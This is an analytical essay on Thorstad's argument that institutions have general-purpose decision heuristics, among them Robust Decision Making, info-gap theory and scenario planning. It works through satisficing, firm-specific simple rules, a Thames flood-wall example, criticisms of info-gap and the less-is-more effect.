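# Thorstad on general-purpose heuristics for institutions under deep uncertainty

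## Heuristics for individuals, heuristics for institutions and the gap between them

A heuristic is a decision procedure that ignores some of the available information, or skips some of the inferences that information would support, to reach good decisions without excessive effort. Psychologists have long studied the heuristics of individual people, and business scholars have more recently studied those of companies. In *General-purpose institutional decision-making heuristics* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad starts from the observation that many heuristics for individuals work on all sorts of problems, while most of those documented for companies apply only to a single firm or industry. He argues that institutions have general-purpose heuristics too, and that these include the methods planners have built for decision-making under deep uncertainty (DMDU methods), which they use when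 nobody can supply reliable probabilities.

Thorstad holds that institutions should sometimes use DMDU methods, but he does not address whether they actually think this way. He also expects that other general heuristics for institutions exist. The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science accepted the paper on 13 August 2022 but did not publish it until 21 October 2025.

### Satisficing and the adaptive toolbox

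Thorstad explains heuristics with the example of a woman buying an apple. She wants one that is ripe, unblemished, medium-sized and under three dollars a pound. She looks at apples one at a time and buys the first that meets all four conditions, without asking where it grew or looking at the rest of the display. A more thorough shopper might find a slightly better apple, but the search would take several hours.

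The apple buyer is satisficing, which means she sets a standard of "good enough" (an aspiration level) and takes the first option that meets it. *Heuristics as adaptive decision strategies in management* (Artinger, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) divides this procedure into rules for searching, stopping and choosing. Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in the 1950s because the standard theory of rational choice requires more calculation than anyone can do. In one of his examples, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, a chess player who followed the textbook method of game theory would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

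Satisficing is one tool in what the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls the adaptive toolbox, the stock of fast heuristics that individuals use. These heuristics require little memory, attention or computation, and Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that both evolution and experience have fitted them to the problems people face. Some do only one job, such as the rule that a baseball outfielder can catch a fly ball by running until it appears to come at him in a straight line. Satisficing applies much more widely. Thorstad cites favourable discussions of it as a strategy for foraging, learning new capabilities and academic research, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds choosing a mate and choosing a parking spot.

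### Simple rules

Research on companies gives a different picture. The strategy scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt gave the name "simple rules" to the short, firm-specific rules that companies use to decide quickly. Eisenhardt and Sull (2001), in *Strategy as Simple Rules*, drew on dozens of firms in fast-moving markets and found that managers usually did best with two to seven such rules for an important process. When the networking company Cisco first set out to grow by acquisition, its rule was to buy only companies with at most 75 employees, 75% of them engineers. At Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, the rule was that managers cancelled a project if a key member of its development team chose to leave for another project within the company.

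Thorstad separates two ways in which a rule can be narrow. Its domain of applicability is the set of problems to which anyone could coherently apply it. Its domain of rationality is the subset of those problems for which using it would be rational. Cisco's rule is narrow in both ways. It doesn't apply to hiring, pricing or product design, because a cap on a target's headcount makes sense only when a firm is choosing which company to buy. Even among firms that buy others, most would do badly if they followed it. A restaurant chain has no work for that many engineers, and a company with a very high market share may want to buy a large rival to reduce competition.

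The rule suited Cisco itself only for a while. As the company's home market became clearer, Eisenhardt and Sull report, managers moved to five criteria, including a shared vision of the industry, a compatible culture and a location near Cisco. They approved targets that met all five, gave further consideration to those that met four, and rejected the rest. Cisco later relaxed these criteria too, especially location. In Stanford eCorner's *Mergers and Acquisition at Cisco* (2013), Padmasree Warrior, then the company's chief technology and strategy officer, sorted its acquisitions into three kinds. One was the large, complex platform deal that affects revenue at once, and probably few of those targets would meet a limit of 75 employees.

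### The gap argument

From this contrast Thorstad builds an argument that general institutional heuristics are out there to find. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Many heuristics for individuals are general. People can apply them to many kinds of problem, and often rationally.
2. The institutional heuristics that researchers have studied so far are mostly specific to a firm or an industry.
3. No known difference between individuals and institutions would explain so large a gap.
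4. So we should expect general heuristics for institutions to exist.

Thorstad concludes only that it would be surprising if there were no such heuristics. He needs a separate argument to show that DMDU methods are among them.

The premise about what researchers have studied is true, but it may reflect the researchers' choices more than the nature of institutions. Bingham and Eisenhardt (2011), in *Rational Heuristics*, observe that psychologists typically study universal heuristics, common across individuals, while several strategy studies describe heuristics specific to particular firms. Their own study shows how firm-specific findings can arise. They followed six technology ventures from Singapore, the United States and Finland as each expanded abroad, conducted about 50 interviews, and counted a lesson as learned when at least two informants independently described it. Executives asked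 what they learned from entering Sweden will describe rules for entering countries, not a general method for making decisions, even if their firm has one. So the lack of studied examples is weak evidence that institutions lack general-purpose heuristics. That helps Thorstad's conclusion, but it also removes part of the puzzle, because a contrast that results from what two fields chose to study needs no deeper explanation.

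The contrast also may not compare like with like. Satisficing is a general form that leaves open what the options are and what counts as good enough, while Cisco's rule specifies both. The individual counterpart of Cisco's rule is "ripe, unblemished, medium-sized and under three dollars a pound", which is as useless outside the fruit aisle as the 75% rule is outside acquisitions. In fact, a company that bought the first target to meet Cisco's two conditions would be satisficing. Institutional rules also share general forms. Bingham and Eisenhardt found that their six firms' rules differed in detail but fell into the same few types: which opportunities to select, how to pursue them, in what order of priority and at what pace. Much of the gap closes when general forms are compared with each other. If anything, this makes it easier to believe that general institutional heuristics exist, but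 it also means that the argument is surprising partly because of the examples chosen.

Firms already use some general heuristics. Artinger and colleagues describe managers in Europe, North America, Japan, Brazil and India who class a customer as inactive after a fixed interval without a purchase. Across several industries, this rule did at least as well as much more complex statistical models. They also report a test of tallying, or counting the points for and against an option without weighting them. Researchers took 561 funding applications from early-stage ventures, each scored on 37 attributes. They used 383 of them to set thresholds for the number of good and bad points, then predicted whether the other 178 would succeed. Tallying classified as many ventures correctly as a regression model did and was better at identifying the successes, which failures outnumbered ten to one.

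Thorstad allows for cases like these, granting that institutions sometimes do well with the tools individuals use, particularly small institutions with problems like those of individuals. The examples go somewhat beyond small institutions, but they all involve decisions that are made repeatedly, where one wrong call about a customer does little harm. They don't show what a government should do about a decision that it makes only once and whose consequences last a century.

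A more serious worry is that company rules may work because they are specific, as Eisenhardt and Sull think. They warn managers against broad principles, which give little concrete guidance to someone deciding whether to enter a market, and recommend rules tailored to a single process. Their best example compares Cisco with the steelmaker Ispat, which also grew by acquisition. Ispat bought troubled, established, state-owned mills anywhere in the world, while Cisco bought young, well-run, venture-backed companies, at first mostly close to home. Both companies prospered with nearly opposite rules. In Stanford eCorner's *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (2024), Eisenhardt makes the same point about food. The writer Michael Pollan's advice to eat mostly plants does not suit Stanford's football team, whose own rules are to stay hydrated and eat breakfast. A recent review by Cristofaro (2025),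 *A framework for Understanding heuristic shifts and adaptation*, likewise attributes the power of simple rules to their fit with local constraints.

If that is right, the gap argument may miss a difference between individuals and firms. Unlike the apple buyer, who isn't competing with other shoppers, a company in a competitive market wants to do something its rivals don't, and a rule that suits everybody gives it no advantage.

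The evidence that specific rules cause success is thin. Eisenhardt and Sull mostly describe companies that were doing well at the time, without a comparison group of firms that used general rules, and Enron, one of the companies they showcased, collapsed within the year. They also show that a narrow rule can hurt a firm. The American bank Banc One grew by buying successful regional banks and letting them run themselves, until competitors merged their operations and undercut it. Rules also don't always get narrower as firms learn. One of the ventures in Bingham and Eisenhardt's study began by selling to "governments, insurance companies, and banks". It later replaced that list with any organisation that had extensive proprietary data and could pay, which led it to oil companies in Saudi Arabia and manufacturers in China.

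Most importantly, developing a good specific rule takes experience with similar cases. Cisco could learn from one acquisition how to judge the next. An institution that faces a new kind of problem and has no rival to outdo lacks both that experience and a competitive reason to want a specific rule. The worry about specificity is much weaker for such institutions, and Thorstad turns to their problems.

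### Deep uncertainty and the Thames

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the probabilities, the outcomes of options or the values of those outcomes are unknown or disputed. The term has no generally accepted definition, and Thorstad explains it through an example. The Thames Estuary 2100 project set out to reinforce the wall along the river through central London, with improvements meant to last a century. The project had to decide how high to build. A wall that was too low would leave historic parts of the city open to flooding as seas rose, while one that was too high would waste billions of pounds and dampen London's economy.

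It is hard to get an answer from a climate model. General circulation models, the large computer simulations of the global climate, do not reliably predict local conditions, and over such long periods even the global changes are substantially uncertain. Leading climate scientists are often unwilling to commit to a full probability distribution for the planet, let alone for one stretch of river.

The textbook method is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, $V = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A simplified version of the Thames decision is whether to add an extra metre of wall at cost $C$ to prevent a flood that would do damage $D$ and has probability $p$. If only money counts, the metre is worth building when $pD > C$, that is, when $p > C/D$. With invented figures of £2 billion for the metre and £100 billion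 for the flood, the threshold is 2%. If experts could defend any probability between 0.5% and 10%, the metre is worth building at 10% but not at 0.5%, and more careful arithmetic will not settle the choice. The planners of Thames Estuary 2100 kept the traditional tools of decision theory but added ideas from DMDU methods.

### Criteria of rightness and decision procedures

In an earlier paper, Andreas Mogensen and Thorstad distinguished two kinds of help that such methods could offer, a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is a standard that determines which actions are right, whether or not anyone deliberates by it. A decision procedure is a process that an agent follows to reach a decision. Philosophers often treat maximising expected utility as a criterion of rightness and heuristics as decision procedures.

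The standard for a correct choice can differ from the method recommended for making it, without contradiction. Someone might hold that the right apple to buy is the one with the highest expected utility, and still advise the shopper to take the first decent one she sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws a similar distinction in arithmetic. Peano's axioms set the standard for correct sums, but nobody would recommend them for teaching children to add.

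Mogensen and Thorstad left open whether DMDU methods are criteria of rightness or decision procedures. In the later paper, Thorstad defends them only as procedures and accepts that he must therefore deny that they are new criteria of rightness. The distinction matters because someone committed to expected utility has reason to reject a DMDU method as an account of which wall height is right, but may still tell London's planners to use it. Thorstad's defence therefore doesn't settle what makes one height the right one. He also still has to show that the methods are procedures, since several of them include a rule for the final choice that could easily be read as a criterion.

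## Three methods for deep uncertainty, and why Thorstad calls them heuristics

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* covers three families of DMDU methods: Robust Decision Making (RDM), info-gap decision theory and scenario-based decision-making. Planners who use them do most of their work before the final choice, when they decide which futures to consider and which policies to compare. Thorstad calls the methods heuristics largely because of this preparatory work.

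### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, the American policy research organisation, developed RDM around the year 2000. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The planners of a sea wall would go through roughly these steps:

1. Build a computer model that links sea level, wall height, building cost and flood damage.
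2. List some candidate policies, such as three wall heights.
3. Generate a large set of plausible futures by varying the model's uncertain inputs.
4. Run each policy in each future and score the result. The usual score is regret, the difference between the policy's result in that future and the best result any available policy would have had there.
5. Search the results for the conditions under which a promising policy does badly.
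6. Use those failures to design new policies or to pick more revealing futures, and repeat until the improvements become small or the analysis becomes too expensive.

An invented example with only three futures shows the arithmetic. The table gives each wall's total cost in billions of pounds, including flood damage, with its regret in brackets.

| | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
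| Low wall | 1 (0) | 7 (4) | 21 (15) |
| Middle wall | 3 (2) | 3 (0) | 10 (4) |
| High wall | 6 (5) | 6 (3) | 6 (0) |

Suppose the planners count a regret of 4 or less as good enough. The low wall has more regret than that if the sea rises a lot, and the high wall does if it rises a little, so only the middle wall is good enough in every future. Choosing it for that reason is robust satisficing, which means preferring the option that stays good enough over the widest range of futures.

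Which wall expected cost favours depends on the probabilities. If small, moderate and large rises have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the middle wall has an expected cost of 3.7, against 4.8 for the low wall. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the low wall is cheaper, at 2.60 against 3.35. Planners who cannot choose between these two sets of probabilities can still see that the middle wall never does very badly. But their verdict depends on where they set the limit on regret. With a limit of 5, the high wall also passes in every scenario, and with a limit of 3, no wall does. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) found no guidance from RDM's developers on what counts as a small regret, and they presume that decision-makers set the limit themselves.

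The planners would then use the table to look for options that weren't on their original list. The middle wall does worst when the sea rises a lot, so an engineer might suggest giving it foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later. If this version costs 4, 4 and 7 in the three futures, its regrets are 3, 1 and 1. It would still pass in all three futures if the planners tightened their regret limit to 3, but none of the original walls would.

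Real applications are much larger. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They simulated an economy of varied consumers and firms whose choices affected one another over time. Some inputs, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide, were known fairly precisely, while others had only a plausible range. There were far too many combinations of inputs to run, so the researchers used a search algorithm to select 1,611 to represent the rest. They found that the combined policy could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences differed and if new technologies either became cheaper with scale or users learned from them. Finally, RDM analysts search the full set of combinations for counterexamples to their recommendation.

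With this many futures, analysts need help to see where a policy fails. RDM analysts use a technique called scenario discovery, which Helgeson (2018) explains in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* through David Groves and Lempert's study of water supply in southern California. Groves and Lempert had 24 strategies and a model of urban demand with 16 uncertain inputs, from which they sampled 500 combinations of values. They took the strategy that looked best on the state's own projections and marked each future in which another strategy beat it by more than a set amount. An algorithm then looked for simple regions of the input space that contained most of these failures. They settled on two regions, one in which demand grew slowly and the strategy built too much, and one in which demand grew fast and it built too little. They needed only three of the 16 inputs to describe these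 regions.

### Info-gap and scenarios

Planners who use info-gap decision theory start from a single best guess and ask how wrong it could be before an option stops being satisfactory. Its developer is Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich is its most persistent critic, and Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, writes the robustness of an option $q$ as

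$$\hat{\alpha}(q) = \max\Big\{\alpha \ge 0 : \min_{u \in U(\alpha,\tilde{u})} R(q,u) \ge r_c\Big\}.$$

Here $\tilde{u}$ is the best guess, $U(\alpha,\tilde{u})$ is the set of values within an error $\alpha$ of it, $R(q,u)$ is the result of option $q$ if the true value is $u$, and $r_c$ is the lowest satisfactory result. Robustness is therefore the largest error within which even the worst result is satisfactory. If the best guess for sea-level rise is 1.0 metre and a wall is adequate up to 1.5 metres, the wall's robustness is 0.5 metres.

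If the requirement covers only flood safety, a taller wall always scores higher, so the requirement has to include cost as well. Analysts can also make the requirement stricter and see how much robustness they lose.

*Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim 2012) recommends info-gap when nobody can say how large the errors might be. Planning for the worst case requires some idea of what it is. Scientists who disagree about long-range climate models may be unable to provide that, but they may still be willing to give a best guess.

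Scenario-based decision-making needs much less mathematics. Planners describe a few contrasting futures, usually two to four, and consider how each option would do in them. An oil company might ask how a drilling project would do if the region's politics were stable, moderately stable or unstable. Royal Dutch/Shell developed the method to plan long-term investments when oil prices and politics were hard to predict. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that forecasts worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that their errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous from the early 1970s. Scenario planners choose a few futures that will make managers think, whereas RDM analysts try to represent the range of what could plausibly happen.

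### The four marks

Thorstad looks for four features typical of heuristics and finds all four in most DMDU methods. He does not test the methods against a definition of "heuristic" because no definition is generally accepted and most have exceptions.

One is neglect of information, which means ignoring information relevant to the outcomes people care about. Thorstad points out that RDM analysts pick the futures that seem useful for the policy question, and that scenario planners sometimes choose scenarios to challenge managers' assumptions instead of covering all the possibilities. In an example from Helgeson's paper, researchers studying Boston's reservoirs set a target, a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year, and worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which the existing system would miss it. This sorted every possible climate into two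 groups, too dry and wet enough, so a climate that cut reliability to 90% went into the same group as one that cut it to 30%.

People using heuristics also draw only some of the inferences that their information supports. Thorstad cites info-gap as evidence. Analysts may build a detailed model, but they use it only to find the largest tolerable error. For the wall above, they learn that it holds up to 1.5 metres. They do not work out how bad the flood would be at 1.6 or 3 metres, although Londoners would prefer the smaller flood.

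The remaining marks concern how much of the decision process a method covers. Models of heuristics usually include instructions for building a picture of the problem, and so do DMDU methods. Writers on scenarios give detailed advice on how to construct them, and RDM analysts often interview experts and interested parties before settling on a set of futures. Helgeson thinks the main difference between DMDU research and decision theory is that DMDU researchers give advice on how to draw up the table of options, states of the world and consequences, while decision theorists typically start from a finished one.

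Finally, heuristics combine searching for options with choosing among them. The apple buyer decides on each apple as she finds it, and the planners in the wall example found their most robust option only by seeing where an earlier one performed worst.

Thorstad argues that a criterion of rightness would have none of these features, because nobody has to carry it out. It doesn't need to save effort. If planners leave the depth of a flood out of their analysis, the depth still affects whether they built the right wall. A standard for correct walls also wouldn't include advice on whom to interview.

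### Do the marks single out these methods?

This argument works as a contrast with criteria, but it is more natural to compare the methods with another procedure. An analyst who tried to maximise expected utility on the Thames would also have to leave out variables, ask experts for probabilities, draw up a list of walls and stop at some point. Helgeson says that repeatedly reformulating the problem is typical of applied decision analysis in general, though it may matter even more under deep uncertainty. Thorstad allows that some methods of decision analysis may be institutional heuristics but denies that all of them must be.

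Two of the marks, model-building and joining search to choice, don't distinguish heuristics from other procedures. If an agency had unlimited time and considered every possible wall and every relevant fact, a full description of its procedure would still have to include how to build the model and how to look for walls. So these marks are good evidence that DMDU methods are procedures, but only the two marks of frugality can show that the methods are heuristics.

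Frugal is an odd description of a method that takes thousands of simulations. Thorstad introduces this feature with Gigerenzer's "fast-and-frugal" heuristics and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of quick, low-effort thinking, and RDM resembles neither. Thorstad himself describes DMDU methods as costly, time-consuming and unsuitable for low-stakes decisions. Examining 1,611 futures is frugal compared with examining all of them, but so is any analysis that can be finished. RDM also takes much more work than the expected-cost calculation above, which needed three multiplications and a sum for each wall. Thorstad instead compares RDM with a probabilistic model good enough to match its decisions, which he thinks would take far more resources. The marks can't establish that claim about resources and performance.

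Leaving out probabilities isn't always neglect, because planners can't ignore information they don't have. It would be neglect if all their experts agreed that a large rise was less likely than a moderate one and the planners still gave both futures equal weight. RDM analysts sometimes consider probabilities. Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was best at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from classical assumptions, and found that the combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or high.

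The best evidence that RDM is frugal comes from what analysts do after the simulations. In the California study, they reduced 16 inputs to three so that officials could understand the result, which made it less accurate. The two regions contained only 75% of the failures, and the strategy succeeded in more than a third of the simulations within them. Helgeson contrasts this with a common view in decision theory, on which careful deliberation divides the possibilities ever more finely. The analysts chose to discard detail they already had, much as a satisficer ignores where an apple grew. RDM seems to need a lot of computing but to leave people with less to think about. Scenario-based decision-making is a more straightforward case of a heuristic, since considering only three futures is clearly frugal.

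RDM and robust satisficing are different things. Mogensen and Thorstad say that robust satisficing "is not a search heuristic". Someone who applies it compares all the options together, whereas the apple buyer searches through them one at a time. Comparing them together is necessary when the score is regret, because nobody can calculate a wall's regret without knowing what the other walls would have cost. RDM as a whole does involve search, since participants propose new options as they go. Thorstad's later argument is therefore strongest when applied to the whole method. Robust satisficing, the choice rule, does not by itself join search to choice or offer advice on building models, so someone could still treat it as a criterion of rightness. RDM's developers may not mind, since they have written that RDM does not determine the best strategy and only reduces a complicated problem to a few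 trade-offs.

### The objection that the methods are not new

Critics have objected that DMDU methods are old decision rules under new names. Sniedovich proves that info-gap, for example, is an instance of maximin, Abraham Wald's 1945 rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Ben-Haim had presented info-gap as radically different from all existing theories of decision under uncertainty.

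The proof amounts to describing info-gap as a game. The planner picks a wall and names a margin of error, and nature then picks any sea level within that margin. If the wall is still satisfactory at that level, the planner scores the margin she named, and otherwise she scores zero. If the best guess is 1.0 metres and she picks the wall that holds up to 1.5, naming a margin of 0.5 scores 0.5, but naming 0.6 scores zero because nature will pick 1.6. The best score she can guarantee with a given wall is that wall's robustness.

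Ben-Haim replies that the two approaches answer different questions. People use worst-case analysis to ask how bad things could get and info-gap to ask how wrong their models could be, so the two sometimes lead to different policies. That is true but compatible with the proof. The policies can differ because info-gap applies maximin to margins of error, while an ordinary worst-case analysis applies it to costs or damage.

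RDM also has an older precursor. In the 1960s Martin Starr proposed that someone with no idea of the probabilities should consider every possible assignment of them, weight these equally, and choose the option that is best on the largest share. In the wall example, with the original three options, the middle wall has the lowest expected cost on about 62% of assignments, the high wall on 33% and the low wall on 5%. Robust satisficing can work the same way, but choose the option that is "good enough" on the largest share. If "good enough" means an expected regret of 4 or less, the middle wall qualifies on every assignment, the high wall on 90% and the low wall on 27%. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Lempert has presented this rule as inspired by Starr's.

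Thorstad accepts that the choice rules may be familiar but replies that much of what is new comes before the choice. Maximin and Starr's criterion don't help with building a model, finding options or deciding when to stop, which are often the hardest parts under deep uncertainty. This is a good defence of RDM, since Starr's rule would not lead anyone to the two regions in the California study. It is a weaker defence of info-gap, which relies more on its formula, and it doesn't support Ben-Haim's original claim, which was about the theory itself. Decision analysts were also already reformulating problems as they went, so the methods differ more from decision theory than from the practice of decision analysis.

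Sniedovich's separate and more damaging complaint is that info-gap analysts test options only near one guess, which under severe uncertainty is likely to be badly wrong. He says explicitly that the method's use of maximin is not the flaw. He proves that an option's robustness stays the same however far the possible values extend beyond the region tested. The wall in the example therefore scores 0.5 whether the sea could rise by two metres or by five. He makes the same point in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012).

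Relying on a best guess does little harm when a wall can only be too low, because the taller wall is more robust whatever the guess. When options can fail in both directions, the ranking can depend on the guess. Suppose wall A is satisfactory for rises between 0.4 and 1.5 metres and wall B for rises between 0.7 and 3.0 metres, and each is a waste of money if the rise is below its range. With a best guess of 1.0 metre, A ranks first because its robustness is 0.5 and B's is only 0.3, even though B's range is about twice as wide. If the guess moves to 1.3 metres, A's robustness falls to 0.2 and B's rises to 0.6.

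Ben-Haim answers that starting from a guess does not make the analysis local. Planners can be confident in an option over a wide range if its robustness is large, but only near the guess if it is small. Analysts have to judge whether the robustness is large or small. But to judge whether half a metre is large, they need some idea of how wrong the guess could be, and info-gap is meant for people who have no such idea.

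Thorstad's reply about novelty doesn't address this problem, since a procedure can be new in every step before the choice and still test options against the wrong futures. If info-gap is a heuristic, he could say that it suits situations where the best guess is fairly good, but Sniedovich would respond that the uncertainty is then no longer severe. A better repair is to repeat the analysis from several guesses, as Sniedovich advises, though this makes info-gap more like RDM. The complaint applies less to RDM because its analysts spread their futures across the whole plausible range and then look for counterexamples, but they too depend on experts to say where that range ends.

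## Whether institutions have good reason to use these methods

Some heuristics are bad, so a planning agency could accept that DMDU methods are heuristics and still refuse to use them. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad argues that DMDU methods are often rational for institutions because they suit the ways institutions differ from individuals. He identifies four such differences, and thinks each counts against importing toolbox heuristics such as satisficing and in favour of DMDU methods.

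### Four differences between institutions and individuals

Institutions usually have more cognitive ability than individuals. People often rely on simple rules because they can't carry out anything harder, but a government department can hire consultants, gather evidence and build models. DMDU methods require this capacity. *A New Decision Science for Complex Systems* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of the Colorado River that the US Bureau of Reclamation carried out with seven states. Analysts tested strategies against 24,000 possible futures, scored the results on 26 measures and discussed them with interested parties in dozens of workshops over two years.

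However, being able to use a demanding method is not a reason to use it. A department that can afford RDM can often afford a probabilistic model too, and Thorstad points out that institutions can sometimes gather evidence that reduces their uncertainty enough to make heuristics less appropriate. But many agencies can't pay for the simulation model that RDM needs.

Institutions also tend to deliberate collectively, and Thorstad doubts that satisficing suits groups. A shopper can easily decide what counts as a good enough apple, but a committee may struggle to agree on how much of each good would be satisfactory, or even on which goods matter. Analysts usually apply DMDU methods through structured consultation with experts, officials and interested parties, and Lempert says that RDM promotes learning and consensus among them.

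But robust satisficing also needs a threshold. In the earlier example of the three Thames walls, none passed with a regret limit of 3, and two passed when the limit was raised to 5. A committee that can't agree on an aspiration level has no obvious way to agree on that limit. If anything, regret is harder to agree on than the size of an apple, because someone first has to combine flood damage, building costs and everything else into one score.

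RDM's developers have a partial answer. They call their approach "agree on decisions", in contrast to the usual practice of asking everyone to agree on assumptions first. People who disagree about the future, or about what is good enough, may still accept the same policy. The middle wall with stronger foundations never had a regret above 3, so committee members with limits of 3, 4 and 5 could all vote for it without settling their disagreement. Sometimes the search won't find such an option. Lempert and colleagues also describe a 2007 RAND study of terrorism insurance, prepared while Congress was debating whether to renew a federal programme. A supporter of renewal cited it on the Senate floor, and opponents called it "insidious".

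Some institutions resemble individuals in that one person runs them. Thorstad replies that DMDU methods can still help when one leader decides but many people take part in the deliberation.

Institutions also differ from people in where their strategies come from. Defenders of the adaptive toolbox argue that evolution has shaped both people's heuristics and their sense of when to use them. Institutions have to learn all their strategies, so this argument can't show that a toolbox heuristic will work for them. Thorstad appeals instead to the history of DMDU methods. Planners developed them over the last half-century for the problems of modern institutions, as Shell did with scenarios, and he takes this as evidence that they suit such problems.

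This is the weakest of the four points. Evolution is evidence that animals' heuristics are good because animals with bad ones left fewer descendants. A method developed inside an institution has comparable support only if people noticed its failures and corrected them. Shell's planners could compare their scenarios with the oil price within a few years, but nobody will know for decades whether the planners on the Thames chose well. Methods can also survive for reasons other than quality. Thorstad notes that institutions are prone to defensive decision-making, choosing what will be easiest to justify if things go wrong, and a large computer study is easy to justify. Cisco's managers revised their acquisition rules as they went, so feedback supports those rules better than it supports RDM.

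Finally, institutions often face higher stakes. Thorstad doubts that anyone should buy an orchard by making the kind of quick, satisfactory choice that makes sense for an apple. DMDU methods are meant for large decisions. The Delta Stewardship Council's *Understanding Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2024), which summarises a seminar for Californian water planners, advises that the effort can be worthwhile when decisions are complex, costly and difficult to reverse. In *Scenarios Emergent!*, Lempert (2017) bases the choice of method on how deep the uncertainty is, how complex the problem is and how many opportunities there are to hedge.

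High stakes are a reason to put more resources into a decision only if the extra resources improve it. They plausibly do for decisions about orchards, but defenders of simple rules deny that they do in other cases.

The four differences behind the argument from fit may favour DMDU methods over the satisficing a shopper uses to choose fruit, but they don't favour them over their main rival, conventional probabilistic modelling. Suppose a large agency hired a team to build a probabilistic model, consulted experts on the inputs and chose the policy with the highest expected utility. That procedure would also demand high ability, could be collective, would be learned and would suit high stakes.

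### Why not maximise expected utility?

Thorstad calls this the "flat-footed objection". Expected utility theory is familiar and well supported, so why should an institution use anything else?

His reply relies on the distinction between criteria of rightness and decision procedures. Someone can judge procedures, as well as actions, by expected utility. If $V(d)$ is the value of whatever option procedure $d$ leads to, and $C(d)$ is the cost of carrying it out, the best procedure is the one with the highest

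$$E[V(d)] - C(d).$$

The formula doesn't require $d$ to involve calculating expected utilities. In an example Thorstad borrows from moral philosophy, a parent who acts directly out of love will sometimes favour the family too much, but calculating the expected utility of each kindness would breed coldness and distrust. Not calculating may therefore be better even by the standard of expected utility.

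This answers anyone who assumes that the right standard must also be the right method, but it does not show that DMDU methods score highest. To argue that they do, Thorstad draws on three traditional defences of heuristics: that they balance accuracy against effort, that agents often can't use the more complex method, and that simpler methods are sometimes more accurate.

The defence from effort is that a Bayesian model (one that assigns probabilities to everything uncertain and updates them on evidence) would be so expensive to build well enough to match DMDU methods that most institutions couldn't afford it. Thorstad gives no figures. Suppose an RDM study of the Thames cost £2 million and a better probabilistic model cost £5 million. The extra £3 million is 0.15% of the £2 billion assumed earlier for a metre of wall, so even a slight improvement in the decision would repay it. Saving effort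 matters more when less is at stake, but those are the decisions for which Thorstad thinks DMDU methods are too expensive. He seems aware of this, since he says users of DMDU methods often justify them by the quality of the decisions and not merely by the effort they save.

Thorstad's claim that institutions have no usable Bayesian model is stronger. He says most reputable consultants will often refuse to build one under especially deep uncertainty because they can't make it reliable. If an institution can't find anyone competent to build the model, it can't use the method, even if the method is good in theory.

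But an institution could use a rougher method. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, advises governments facing climate change to make their best guesses at the probabilities and maximise expected value anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad think the main worry about this is that a policy that is best on one guess could be catastrophic on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. For instance, the low wall had the lowest expected cost on one of the two earlier sets of probabilities, but it would cost more than three times as much as the high wall if the sea rose a lot.

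An analyst following Broome could respond by repeating the calculation with several sets of probabilities and seeing how the answer changes. This takes an afternoon once the table of costs exists. RDM helps produce the table and suggest new walls, which repeating the calculation does not, but an analyst could use RDM for those tasks and rough probabilities for the final choice. The consultants' refusal shows that a reliable full model is unavailable. It does not show that RDM leads to better choices than rough probabilities do, and Thorstad does not compare the two directly.

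### When less is more

The remaining defence is the less-is-more effect, in which a simpler rule does better than a complex one even if thinking is free. Statisticians explain it by splitting a model's expected error into parts. Suppose that an outcome is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true pattern and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\hat f$ is a model fitted to a sample of data, its expected squared error on a new case is

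$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

The first term is irreducible error, which no model can remove. The second is the square of the model's bias, or how far off its predictions are on average across possible samples. The third is variance, or how much the predictions change from one sample to another. A simple rule tends to have low variance but high bias, because it can't follow a complicated pattern. A complex model tends to have low bias but high variance, because it adjusts to accidents in the data, which is called overfitting.

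Suppose a simple rule has squared bias of 9 and variance of 1, and a complex model has squared bias of 1 and variance of 16. Leaving aside noise, the simple rule has the lower expected squared error, 10 compared with 17. With four times as much data, the variances would fall to roughly 0.25 and 4, and the complex model would have the lower error, 5 compared with 9.25. So simple rules do best when data are scarce relative to the number of things a model has to estimate.

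Investment provides a well-known example, which Thorstad mentions in a note. The 1/N rule is to divide money equally among the $N$ assets available. It ignores past returns, so it has no variance from estimation. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009), in *Optimal versus Naive Diversification*, compared the rule with 14 more sophisticated models on seven datasets and found that none of the models was consistently better. They calculated that, for a portfolio of 25 assets, the standard optimising model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division.

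Banking regulation is a case with much higher stakes. International rules require banks to hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, and large banks may calculate the weights with complex internal models. A simple leverage ratio divides capital by total assets without weighting them. David Aikman and colleagues (2014), in the Bank of England's *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, looked back at more than a hundred large banks and found that the leverage ratio predicted which would fail in the financial crisis better than the risk-weighted ratio did.

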